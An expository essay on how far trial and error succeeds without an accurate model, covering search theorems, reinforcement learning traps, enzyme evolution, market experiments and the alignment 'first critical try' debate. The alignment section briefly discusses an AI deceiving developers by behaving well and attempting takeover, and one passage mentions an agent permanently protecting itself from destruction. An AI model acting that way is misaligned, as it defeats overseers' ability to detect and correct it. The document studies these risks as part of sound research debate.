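Suppose they know instead that the switches form ten groups of three, and that each group adds a separate amount to the machine's output. Each group has eight settings, so the engineers can try all eight while leaving the other 27 switches alone, keep the best, and go on to the next group. This takes 80 trials, or an hour and twenty minutes.

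The engineers still don't know what any switch does. They know only that the best setting for one group stays the best whatever they do to the others. If they are wrong about this, and two groups interact so that changing both would help but changing only one does harm, they may finish their 80 trials at a setting that they can't improve by changing any single group. Their results wouldn't show that a better one exists. If they knew about the interaction, they could treat the two groups as one group of six switches, which has 64 settings, and finish in 128 trials.

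### No free lunch

Some knowledge of this kind is unavoidable, in a sense that David Wolpert and William Macready made precise in 1997. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that all search methods that never test the same option twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options.

For example, suppose each of three boxes may contain a prize, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Someone who opens two boxes has a 3/4 chance of finding at least one prize. That chance is the same whichever two boxes they open, even if they use the contents of the first to choose the second.

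One method can therefore beat another only on problems that suit it. Trial and error can still work, because real problems are more regular than most of those in the average. The average gives equal weight to every assignment of scores, and nearly all of them look like random noise, whereas a slightly thicker beam is usually slightly stronger. A method that makes small changes to the best design so far benefits from this regularity without predicting anything.

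The theorem shows only that a good search method has to fit the problem somehow, not that the searcher needs an accurate model. It limits searchers who build models just as much, since on an average problem they can learn nothing about the untested options from the ones they have tested. A method may fit well enough if it relies on a very rough description of the world, such as "similar designs perform similarly".

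### A proved gap

In reinforcement learning, a model-based method learns what its actions lead to and then plans, while a model-free method learns only which actions earn reward. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that model-free methods can need exponentially more experience.

Under the definition used in this comparison, a model-free learner has a list of candidate scoring functions and perceives a situation only through the scores they give it, so it can't distinguish two situations with the same scores. The model-based learner has a list of candidate models, one of which is true, and sees each situation in full.

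Sun and colleagues then constructed a family of at most 2^H environments, where H is the number of steps in each attempt and the best possible total reward is 1. The model-based learner finds a nearly perfect policy after a number of attempts that grows only as a polynomial in H, such as H² or H³. A model-free learner that makes far fewer than 2^H attempts has, in at least one of these environments, at least a 1/3 chance of ending up with a policy that earns over half a point less than the best.

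Search can be much slower without a model. As a rough illustration, suppose a lock has 30 levers with two positions each, and a small pin drops whenever a lever is in the right position. Someone who understands the pins can set the levers one at a time, in at most 30 tests, while someone who notices only whether the door opens may have to try about a billion combinations.

The theorem is about the worst case, and Sun and colleagues describe its limits. The assumption that a list of models includes the true one is stronger than the assumption that a list of scoring functions includes the right one. With a richer list of scoring functions, a model-free learner may be able to tell the situations apart, and then the theorem no longer applies. Other researchers had found that in problems small enough to list every state in a table, learners with and without a model needed almost the same number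 of attempts. So a model can save an exponential number of trials, but only if the world has hidden structure that the model captures and the other learner can't detect.

### How far natural selection gets, and how fast

Natural selection produced eyes and brains through search, without predicting anything. Suppose that an animal would benefit from ten particular mutations out of 100,000 possible ones. If they help only when all ten are present, they have to be found by chance as one set among about 3 × 10⁴³. If each helps regardless of which others are present, finding all ten takes only about 300,000 random mutations, not counting the time each needs to spread.

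This is why it matters that a partial eye is useful. Without selection, a population could drift through random designs for as long as the Earth exists and never reach a complete eye. With selection, changes that bring even a small benefit become more common, and later generations build on them. Selection can therefore reach very distant designs, but mostly through intermediate ones that work.

It is also slow. A new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of surviving its first generations and spreading, because most carriers of a new mutation are few and unlucky. If it does spread, it takes about

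2 × ln(N) / s generations

to reach everyone, where N is the population and s is the advantage. For a million people and an advantage of 1%, this is about 2,760 generations, or 69,000 years. Yudkowsky has described evolution as stupid but effective, and this slowness is one of the reasons. Bacteria that divide every hour would need under four months for the same number of generations.

Readers of *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* disagreed about how many bits of selection fit into one generation. If half of all children die and their genes alone decide which half, that is 1 bit. One reader added 26.5 bits for selecting the best of 100 million sperm and 10 for a man with as many children as Genghis Khan, doubled the total to 75 to be safe, and still thought a programmer easily exceeds that in a day. Another replied that the true figure is probably only a few bits, but objected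 to the comparison with programming because evolution tests a complete organism in its actual surroundings, and no programmer can evaluate a design for a brain that well.

DragonGod's essay argues that chaos prevents anyone from predicting how a stubbed toe will affect the number of their grandchildren, but selection doesn't need the prediction because it acts on the actual number. Children inherit the result as pain, a simple rule that makes them look after their toes. Competition may do something similar for firms. But an enormous number of organisms have to live and die to establish each rule.

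### Evolving enzymes with and without a model

Laboratories can run this process much faster. In directed evolution, chemists mutate the gene for an enzyme at random, test the variants, keep the best and repeat. In 1993 Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold used this method to adapt subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up proteins, to a solvent that almost disables the natural form. They began with a variant that already had four helpful changes, and three rounds of mutation and testing added six more. The final enzyme was 256 times as efficient in that solvent as the natural one.

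Three rounds could be enough because directed evolution starts from a protein that works, and working proteins tend to have working neighbours one mutation away. Testing random proteins would be hopeless, since *Advancing genetic engineering with active learning* puts the share of possible proteins that do anything useful between 1 in 10¹¹ and 1 in 10⁷⁷.

Sometimes tests take so little effort that a model would save very little work. *Mechanistic and Evolutionary Insights from the Reciprocal Promiscuity* describes a library of 34 million variants of one enzyme, each in a bacterium that needed a weak side activity of that enzyme to grow. Bacteria with the original enzyme took 12 or 13 days to form colonies. The researchers waited two days and picked 32 colonies that had appeared early.

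Models are more useful when a chemist has to measure every variant and the mutations interact. Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, wanted an enzyme to make one of two forms of a molecule, and their starting enzyme gave a yield of only 12%. They chose five positions to change, each of which can hold any of 20 amino acids, giving 3.2 million variants. No single change helped much, and combining the most promising ones failed too. This is like the switches whose groups turn out to interact.

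The researchers tested 216 random variants and trained a model to predict the yield from the five amino acids. They used the model to choose 90 new variants, tested them, retrained the model on the results and chose 90 more. Nearly a third of the first 90 did better than the best random variant. After three rounds and 396 variants, about 0.01% of all possible variants, the best enzyme gave a 93% yield of the desired form. None of its five changes had looked obviously useful on its own.

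Yang and colleagues estimate that changing one position at a time would have taken about five rounds and more laboratory work. They didn't run that experiment, but they simulated the comparison on two other proteins for which nearly all of 160,000 variants had known scores. The model-based method usually beat the average one-at-a-time search, but it used 480 tests per search, while the one-at-a-time method used only about 76 before it ran out of changes to try. The simulation therefore shows that a model helps a search avoid getting stuck, but not that it reaches the same result in fewer tests.

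The model didn't have to be very accurate, either. Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of model, and with one way of describing the proteins, the kind that found the best variants also had the largest average errors and the least reliable uncertainty estimates. This is probably because they averaged the errors over all 160,000 variants. A search for the best few can succeed despite large errors on bad variants, as long as the model doesn't rate those variants as good.

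*Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* points out, however, that if chemists test only the variants with the highest predictions, those variants are very similar, so the next model has little to learn from. FolDE starts with scores from a language model trained on proteins, and in simulations on 20 proteins it found 23% more of the top tenth of variants than the best rival method. But such scores were little use to Yang and colleagues, probably because their reaction doesn't occur in nature.

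Trials can also reveal what a designer left out. *Engineering aldolases as biocatalysts* describes an enzyme that researchers designed on a computer around one reactive lysine (an amino acid). Rounds of mutation made the enzyme more active and introduced a second reactive lysine that wasn't in the design.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People might also improve their tools without understanding much about how they work, by copying the best ones and keeping lucky changes. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in Lille in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, and asked students to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is when it starts.

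The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials and then passed their last two arrangements, with the speeds, to the next student in the chain. The average speed on the last trial rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. After their trials, the students judged which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so the students' understanding hadn't improved with the wheels.

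In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels didn't improve any faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they narrowed their search and stopped trying the arrangements that would have helped them learn about the other factor.

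François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that the test's third option, "no difference", was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. The Lyon group built its own wheel, removed that option, wrote longer tests with 24 questions and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding increased along with the wheel's speed.

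*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people, in which speed rose again. Speed was unrelated to scores on the ten-question test, even without the faulty option, but it was related to the quality of people's written theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measures the wrong skill, because people practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them.

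These results weaken the claim that the students learned nothing, but they don't show that understanding improved the wheels. Understanding could equally be a by-product of trying things. The Lyon group found that people who worked with the wheel without inheriting anything also came to understand it better than people who never used it.

The students also had some intuition about where to search. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* objected that learners "do not tinker at random", and the Lille data support this. Most of the students' wheels had their centre of mass either in the middle or in the quarter where it helps, and Derex's team agreed that good intuitions had sped up the students' progress.

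Derex's team also thought the wheel's simplicity made the test strict, because the wheel should have been easy to understand, but simplicity makes a device easy to search as well. Someone who tried 25 of the wheel's 20,736 arrangements at random, as many as a whole chain of students tried, would on average find one in the best 4%. A bow has many more dimensions, so the experiment can't show how far people would get with one if they understood it as little as the students understood the wheel.

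### Learned proposals and real scores

Recent AI systems for discovering algorithms combine the two kinds of search. Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, a computer runs and scores the result, and the most promising programs are used to generate more proposals. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solutions to about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and set new records on about 20%. One of these records was the first improvement in 56 years to a method for multiplying certain 4 × 4 matrices.

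A program made of random characters would almost never run, and the language model's knowledge of programming rules out nearly all the useless candidates. The scores come from running the programs, so a program that only looks good scores low. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) takes this further with TTT-Discover, which keeps training the language model on the one problem it is trying to solve. TTT-Discover set new records on almost every problem attempted, and its programs for graphics chips ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones.

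It is harder to tell how much each part contributes. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that improve code or settings for recommending and ranking items, which found that none of the developers had compared their system with random search on the same budget. Smith compared independent sampling with an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, run the test and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. On a genetics problem, seven of ten versions of the agent failed to beat independent samples from the same language model, and the full version did worse than independent sampling at seven or eight times the cost. The most successful version saw only the problem and its last attempt.

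Smith concludes that the gains come from what the language model already knows and from selection by real scores. Smith studied only one problem, and its tests were easy to run, which is where careful prediction helps least. The chemists in Yang and colleagues' study, who could make only a few hundred measurements, gained a great deal from predicting results before measuring them.

Some searches cannot use real trials at all. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of AI agents at Google DeepMind looked for quantum computer programs that need fewer resources. No existing machine can run these programs, so the agents had to prove each improvement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Infobae, *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo*, 2026). They reduced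 the resources needed for one program for studying nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8. They could do this without trials because the mathematical rules for such programs are exact, like the rules of chess.

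## What if mistakes cannot be undone?

A chemist who tests a useless enzyme does no serious harm, sees the poor yield within days, and tries another variant. Trial and error works well here because the errors are survivable, visible and quick to appear. It works badly or not at all when one of these conditions fails. Skydivers can't learn from a parachute that doesn't open, managers can't fix a leak that nobody notices, and a forester who plants the wrong trees may not find out for forty years.

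### Surviving enough trials

Suppose each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, meaning a loss that makes further trials impossible. The chance of surviving n trials is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 trials and 0.7% for 500. Someone who wants a 90% chance of surviving 500 trials has to keep the risk per trial to about 0.02%. With a 1% risk per pick, the blind picker who needed an average of 1,024 picks to hit a target would have about a 9% chance of hitting it before ruin.

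A run of trials without a disaster is also limited evidence that the risk is low. Someone who faces a 3% risk in each trial still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them, so 100 safe trials don't rule out a risk of that size. People can learn more from near misses, provided that someone notices and records them. For example, airlines can learn about collisions from planes that came too close to each other.

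When mistakes can be fatal, trial and error is much safer for a population than for an individual. Suppose 1,000 foragers each taste a different unknown mushroom, and each species has a 1% chance of being deadly. About ten foragers die, and the rest know which species to avoid. A single forager who tasted all 1,000 would have about one chance in 23,000 of surviving. Natural selection can continue despite fatal errors because they usually kill an organism and leave the species alive. But a population has this advantage only if its members' failures are separate. If the 1,000 foragers cook all their mushrooms in one pot and everyone eats from it, they are no safer than the forager who tasted every species.

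### Why no learner is safe everywhere

A trap is a state from which no later action can recover what was lost, so a system that enters one has left Flint's basin of attraction for good. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent has two actions. In one possible world, the first action earns a point at every step, and the second leads to a state where the agent earns nothing for ever. In the other world, the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking all its future points. If it starts with the first action with probability q, it expects to lose a share 1 − q of all the points in the first world and a share q in the second, so it expects to lose at least half in at least one of them.

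Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone regularly puts it back at the start. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for these settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents guaranteed to become optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. If destruction remains possible, such an agent will eventually be destroyed with probability 1. This is true even though "optimal" is a weak requirement here. The agent only has to end up doing as well as possible from wherever it is by then, so an agent in a trap qualifies because nothing could do better there.

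The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it has pulled a lever five times, got nothing and stopped. In some computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, a sixth pull gives the maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent has to pull the lever again. The same argument applies to the seventh pull, and to every other course of action that stays available. If one of these has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

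This relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption, that the real world doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards for ever. An agent that already had such rewards would have no reason to look for better ones.

The theorem sets no limit on how long the agent can last before it is destroyed, and exploration could become so rare that it survives for a very long time. Destruction could also stop being possible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, and compare it to a mental hospital taking away a patient's pens. The word is a little loaded, because it also covers an agent that has permanently protected itself from everything that could destroy it. They reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer bring about its own destruction.

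### Three ways out

One option is to give up the guarantee. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he was right not to test it.

Cohen and colleagues show how a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability, can make the same kind of choice. One lever gives half a point per pull. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and a full point per pull after that. The agent starts out 50% sure that the date will never come and 25% sure that it has already passed. Trying the second lever once is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the lever still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give points is only 1 in 103. The agent would then expect to lose more points than it gained from another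 try, so it stops exploring, even though the second lever might still turn out to be better.

Such an agent depends heavily on its initial beliefs. If it begins fairly sure that raising its left arm leads to disaster, it will never raise that arm and never discover its mistake. Experience tends to correct ordinary errors in a model, but an error about a trap can keep the agent from having the experience that would correct it.

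A second option is to consider only certain worlds, for example those without traps. This is reasonable for a board game, since the players can set up the pieces again, but not for surgery, where a patient can die.

The third is to ask someone who already knows where the dangers are. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it lets a mentor choose the action. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers to it.

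Kosoy calculated how much help is enough when there are finitely many possible worlds, states and actions. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action, but can otherwise be mediocre. The agent keeps a list of worlds still plausible to it. It acts alone only if an action is safe in all of them, and otherwise lets the advisor decide and watches. When the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the upper bound on the agent's average loss per step falls to a tenth, while the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold. A small chance of disaster remains, because the agent drops very improbable worlds from its list and one of them might be the real one.

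*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to worlds with infinitely many states, where an agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. The agent asks for help when a situation doesn't resemble any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Its average loss and its rate of asking both go to zero, but perhaps very slowly. If situations differ in n dimensions, halving the limit on the average loss takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times as many for one dimension and about four million for ten.

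A mentor who would never walk into a trap alone may not recognise one in the middle of somebody else's plan. One critic of Kosoy's approach imagined an agent that starts building a nuclear reactor and, halfway through, hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors.

The mentor must also have got the knowledge from somewhere. Children learn about dangers from their parents, but humanity as a whole had no mentor. Some learning theorists suspect that people have mostly been lucky to live in an environment where a small group can't easily ruin everyone. Others think that people avoided some traps by reasoning about them. A compromise is to begin with actions known to be safe, use them to learn which others are safe, and gradually expand the range. This works only if the safe actions provide evidence about the dangers of the others. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory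 and infra-Bayesianism* calls it a big open question what an agent should do in a world that may contain traps.

### Lessons that arrive too late

People can survive an error and still learn from it too late. Suppose a chemical's harm takes 20 years to appear and manufacturers introduce one new chemical a year. About 20 will be in use before anyone learns that the first was harmful. If manufacturers instead wait for each result before introducing the next chemical, they can try only five in a century. And if conditions change every ten years, each result will be out of date by the time anyone knows it.

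Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are an example of a mistake that could not be undone quickly. Manufacturers introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic gases in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned them from most spray cans. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs worldwide in 1987. The gases stay in the air for decades, so much of the damage was still to come.

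Without a model, the first clear warning would have come after about 55 years instead of 44. The model left out reactions on icy clouds, so it failed to predict the hole over Antarctica. But it correctly predicted that CFCs destroy ozone, which was enough to justify an early ban. The worldwide agreement still came only after people had seen the damage.

### Wildavsky and "trial without error"

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people learn to be safe mainly by making mistakes. Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began, he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), denying that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the highest risk of all. In his book *Searching for Safety*, he argues that resilience, the ability to learn from errors and recover in better shape, is usually a better strategy than trying to prevent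 every harm.

Wildavsky attacked the alternative of allowing a new technology only after solving the problems it will cause. He objected that fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. A ban can also leave people with older dangers, such as the toxic gases that CFCs replaced. Prevention requires a much better model than trial and error does, because someone has to foresee the problems, and regulators in 1930 would hardly have foreseen that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

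Safety engineers have replied that whether something is resilient depends on whose survival counts. A society can rebuild a collapsed bridge, but rebuilding it doesn't help the people who were on it. CFCs are also some evidence against Wildavsky's view, since people used them for decades with little warning of the damage to the ozone layer.

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. So the two sides disagree mainly about which harms are large enough to justify prevention, and people have to judge this before the trial. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) has since used Wildavsky's argument to criticise SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

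### An attempt that has to succeed

Kovařík, in *Control vs Selection*, suggests that civilisation may be badly prepared for problems where trial and error fails. He borrows the terms "selection" and "control" from Demski, but associates selection with work done in the mind. For example, a builder can select by comparing several blueprints and building only the best, or control by starting at once and altering the house as it goes up. Kovařík conjectures that civilisation mostly changes by control, and asks whether dealing with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of mental work, requires selection. He says he isn't confident about this. As one test, he proposes checking whether civilisation has usually done badly at problems that required selection, but he doesn't carry it out.

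Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that people must succeed at alignment (getting an AI to pursue acceptable goals) on the "first critical try", because they can learn from the failures of weak systems but not from a failure that kills everybody. He thinks they would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He also expects several other developers to gain the same destructive capability within two years of the first, so waiting wouldn't solve the problem.

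His argument depends on how much the safe trials reveal. Yudkowsky thinks many problems will appear only in dangerous systems. For example, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers by behaving well.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that the first critical try must succeed but thinks people can learn useful things before it. He expects capabilities to increase gradually, with training continuing throughout, so no system has to move suddenly from safe to dangerous conditions. Researchers can also deliberately study deception in weaker systems. But he worries that companies will be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it in time.

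Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, adds that developers might learn from catching an AI attempting to take over. He also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. The moon landing is also a suitable case for Kovařík's test, and it counts against his conjecture, because NASA compared several routes to the moon on paper before choosing one in 1962. But NASA knew the laws of motion that govern a spacecraft near the moon, and nobody has equally reliable laws for how an AI's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

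Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes relying on catching and correcting misaligned systems, as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. This makes more errors survivable, as long as the safeguards detect them.

In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Kosoy agrees that developers will learn something as they build stronger systems, but worries that they won't learn enough in time. Yudkowsky commented on the review that he doesn't expect a solution on paper to work either. He thinks people should stop and find ways to increase human intelligence first. So he argues against trial and error without claiming that existing models are good enough to replace it.

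Some researchers have become more optimistic. In January 2026, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The same article describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved. Good behaviour in present systems is encouraging, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, so it can't settle whether lessons from those systems will carry over.

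### Moving the trials into a simulator

A simulator makes otherwise fatal errors survivable, so a trainee pilot can crash and try again. But the trials then take place inside a model, so the model's accuracy still matters. Suppose a simulator leaves out a fault that has a 1% chance of causing ruin in each real trial. Even a million simulated trials won't reveal the fault, and the chance of surviving 100 real trials is still at most 37%. Plaut and colleagues similarly argue that a sufficiently general AI agent trained entirely in the laboratory will eventually meet situations that its training didn't include.

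The simulator mainly has to show which actions would lead to ruin, and overestimating the danger does much less harm than underestimating it. An engineer who overestimates the load on a bridge by half wastes steel, but the bridge may collapse if the estimate is too low by half. A deliberately pessimistic model can therefore be quite inaccurate and still keep people safe, although it will rule out some good designs.

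Engineers can also compare the simulator's predictions with the results of trials where failure is acceptable, such as crashing cars with dummies in them. If the two match, that is good evidence that the simulator is accurate for similar crashes, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for anything more extreme. A model that correctly predicts how far a bridge sags under 10, 20 and 30 tonnes may still be wrong about the load that breaks it.

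## Do markets work without anyone holding an accurate model?

A shopkeeper who sets a bad price usually loses a few sales, notices the unsold stock within days and changes the price. Most mistakes in markets are similarly harmless, so markets should suit trial and error well. Economists disputed how much knowledge a market needs in the 1930s and 1940s, long before anyone on LessWrong did, when they argued about whether a socialist government could set prices as well as a market does.

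### Planning by trial and error

An economy is in equilibrium when, at current prices, people want to buy exactly as much of every good as others want to sell. Economists had written this condition as a system of equations, roughly one for each good. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that planners could never solve so many equations in practice.

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners didn't have to solve them. They could announce any set of prices, raise the price of each good that ran short, lower the price of each good in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand for every good. Like the heater's controller, the planners would correct errors without knowing what caused them. Lange thought markets already find prices this way, so planners could copy the method.

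Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people. One person knows about an idle machine and another about a half-empty steamer. Planners can't get these facts from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. Prices let people benefit from each other's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without needing to know whether supply fell or someone found a new use for tin.

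Neither Lange nor Hayek thought anyone needs a model of the whole economy. Both assumed that people know their own costs and wants, and so have accurate models of small parts of it. They differed about feedback. Lange's planners learn only which goods are short, and they revise prices from the centre. Hayek had conceded that trial and error could work if conditions stayed constant, but he thought economic problems arise only because conditions change, so the people who notice a change first have to be free to act on it.

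Nearly thirty years later, Lange admitted that he had assumed his process would reach equilibrium. He said he would now solve the equations on a computer and expected an answer in under a second, although he accepted that some economies were too complex for any computer. A faster computer doesn't meet Hayek's objection, because it still needs the scattered facts as input.

Lange's method later had something like a real trial in the Czech government's privatisation of state firms in the 1990s, which Hanousek and Filer studied in *Lange and Hayek Revisited*. Citizens received points to bid with for shares. Officials set a price for each firm's shares, counted the bids, adjusted the price and invited new bids. In the opening round of the first wave, which covered 988 firms, demand for a firm's shares ranged from less than 1% of the number available to 145 times that number. After five rounds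 in that wave and six in the next, 12–17% of final-round demand was still unmet.

Hanousek and Filer conclude that planners would have little chance of success in a real economy, which has far more goods and a supply that also responds to prices. The Czech officials had an easy task, since supply was fixed and they were willing to leave some shares unsold. But the trial is stronger evidence that Lange's method is slow than that it fails, because the officials could adjust each price only four or five times, and in the first wave unmet demand fell from about 60% to about 15% between the last two rounds.

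### Traders that bid at random

Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how little traders need to know. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that his students had written trading programs and wanted him to enter one too. He and Gode wrote a single line of code that picked prices at random, and the market worked so well that they spent months looking for a bug.

Gode and Sunder's 1993 experiment had twelve traders, half of them buyers and half sellers. Each buyer had a private value for each unit of an unnamed good, and each seller had a private cost. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices and a sale happens when the two meet. Some traders were programs of two kinds, neither of which remembered or learned anything. One kind chose any price up to 200 at random. The other also chose at random, but a buyer never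 bid above its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, Gode and Sunder compared both kinds with business students trading under the same rules, using five patterns of supply and demand.

They measured efficiency, which is the traders' total profit as a share of the highest total possible. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the averages:

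| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random programs, any price | 78.3% |
| Random programs, no loss-making prices | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

A small example shows how random bids can produce a good result. Suppose a seller has one item that cost 40, and one buyer values it at 100 and another at 50. The sale creates a gain of 60 if the first buyer gets the item and 10 if the second does. In each round, both buyers bid a random amount up to their value, and the seller accepts the higher bid if it is at least 40. Otherwise, both bid again. The first buyer gets the item 87% of the time, because bids of up to 100 usually beat bids of up to 50. On average, the sale achieves 89% of the possible gain, compared with 58% if the seller chose a buyer by tossing a coin.

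Much of the market's efficiency also depends on letting traders try again without penalty. If the seller in this example allowed only one round, nearly a third of auctions would end without a sale and efficiency would fall to about 60%. In a simple theoretical market that Sunder describes, random traders achieve 50% efficiency on average if the auction ends after one round, but at least 81% if it continues. Gode and Sunder's auction cancelled all outstanding bids after every sale, so traders kept getting new chances. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated markets of 200 random traders with and without this rule. Average efficiency was 91% with it and 50% when each trader got a single try.

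### What the random traders knew

Gode and Sunder described the ban on loss-making prices as part of the market's discipline, like a budget that buyers can't exceed. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market could enforce the ban, so it is an assumption about the traders. An auctioneer can stop people from spending money they don't have, but can't stop them from paying more than an item is worth to them, because only the buyer knows that value.

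This objection seems right, and it means that the successful programs did have a very small world model. Each one contained one accurate fact, its own value or cost, which predicts whether a sale at a given price would leave it better off. Removing that fact lowered efficiency by about 20 percentage points. Real buyers often don't have this knowledge. Someone who buys a used car may not find out what it is worth to them until it breaks down.

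Efficient trading also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium price. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose ten sellers each have an item that cost them 100, and five buyers each value one at 150. Competing sellers would undercut each other until the price was close to 100. Random traders could agree on any price between 100 and 150, and the average would be about 125 if buyers and sellers met in pairs. Any five sales would still achieve the full gain, because each sale creates a gain of 50 whatever the price. Cliff and Bruten's result is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that random traders find the equilibrium price than against the claim that they trade efficiently.

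Even where the average price is about right, individual prices can vary widely, but a rough model of the other traders is apparently enough to steady them. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used past bids and sales to estimate whether others would accept a price. Cliff and Bruten's programs also came much closer to human results once they could learn in a simple way.

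Some markets require more foresight. Duffy describes experiments by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox in which sellers had to pay a large cost if they traded at all. A seller could recover that cost only by selling enough units, and its sales depended on how many other sellers entered. People did worse than in ordinary double auctions, and random traders did much worse than people.

### Prices that never settle

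Lange's assumption that prices would reach equilibrium is false in general. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, described economies in which prices circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it, even though they rise whenever a good is in short supply and fall whenever it is in surplus.

One such economy has three households. One owns a unit of bread, another a unit of cheese, and the third a unit of wine. The bread owner wants equal amounts of bread and cheese, the cheese owner wants equal amounts of cheese and wine, and the wine owner wants equal amounts of wine and bread. If all three prices are equal, each household sells half of what it owns, and supply equals demand in every market.

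Now suppose that bread costs 2 and the others cost 1. The bread owner has 2 to spend, and a unit each of bread and cheese costs 3, so they want two-thirds of a unit of each. Similarly, the cheese owner wants half a unit each of cheese and wine, and the wine owner wants a third of a unit each of wine and bread. Total demand for bread is exactly one unit, so its price doesn't change under Lange's rule, although bread is the good with the wrong price. The rule raises the price of cheese, which is short by a sixth of a unit, and lowers the price of wine, which has a surplus of a sixth. Bread then starts to get cheaper, but cheese becomes too expensive, followed by wine and then bread again.

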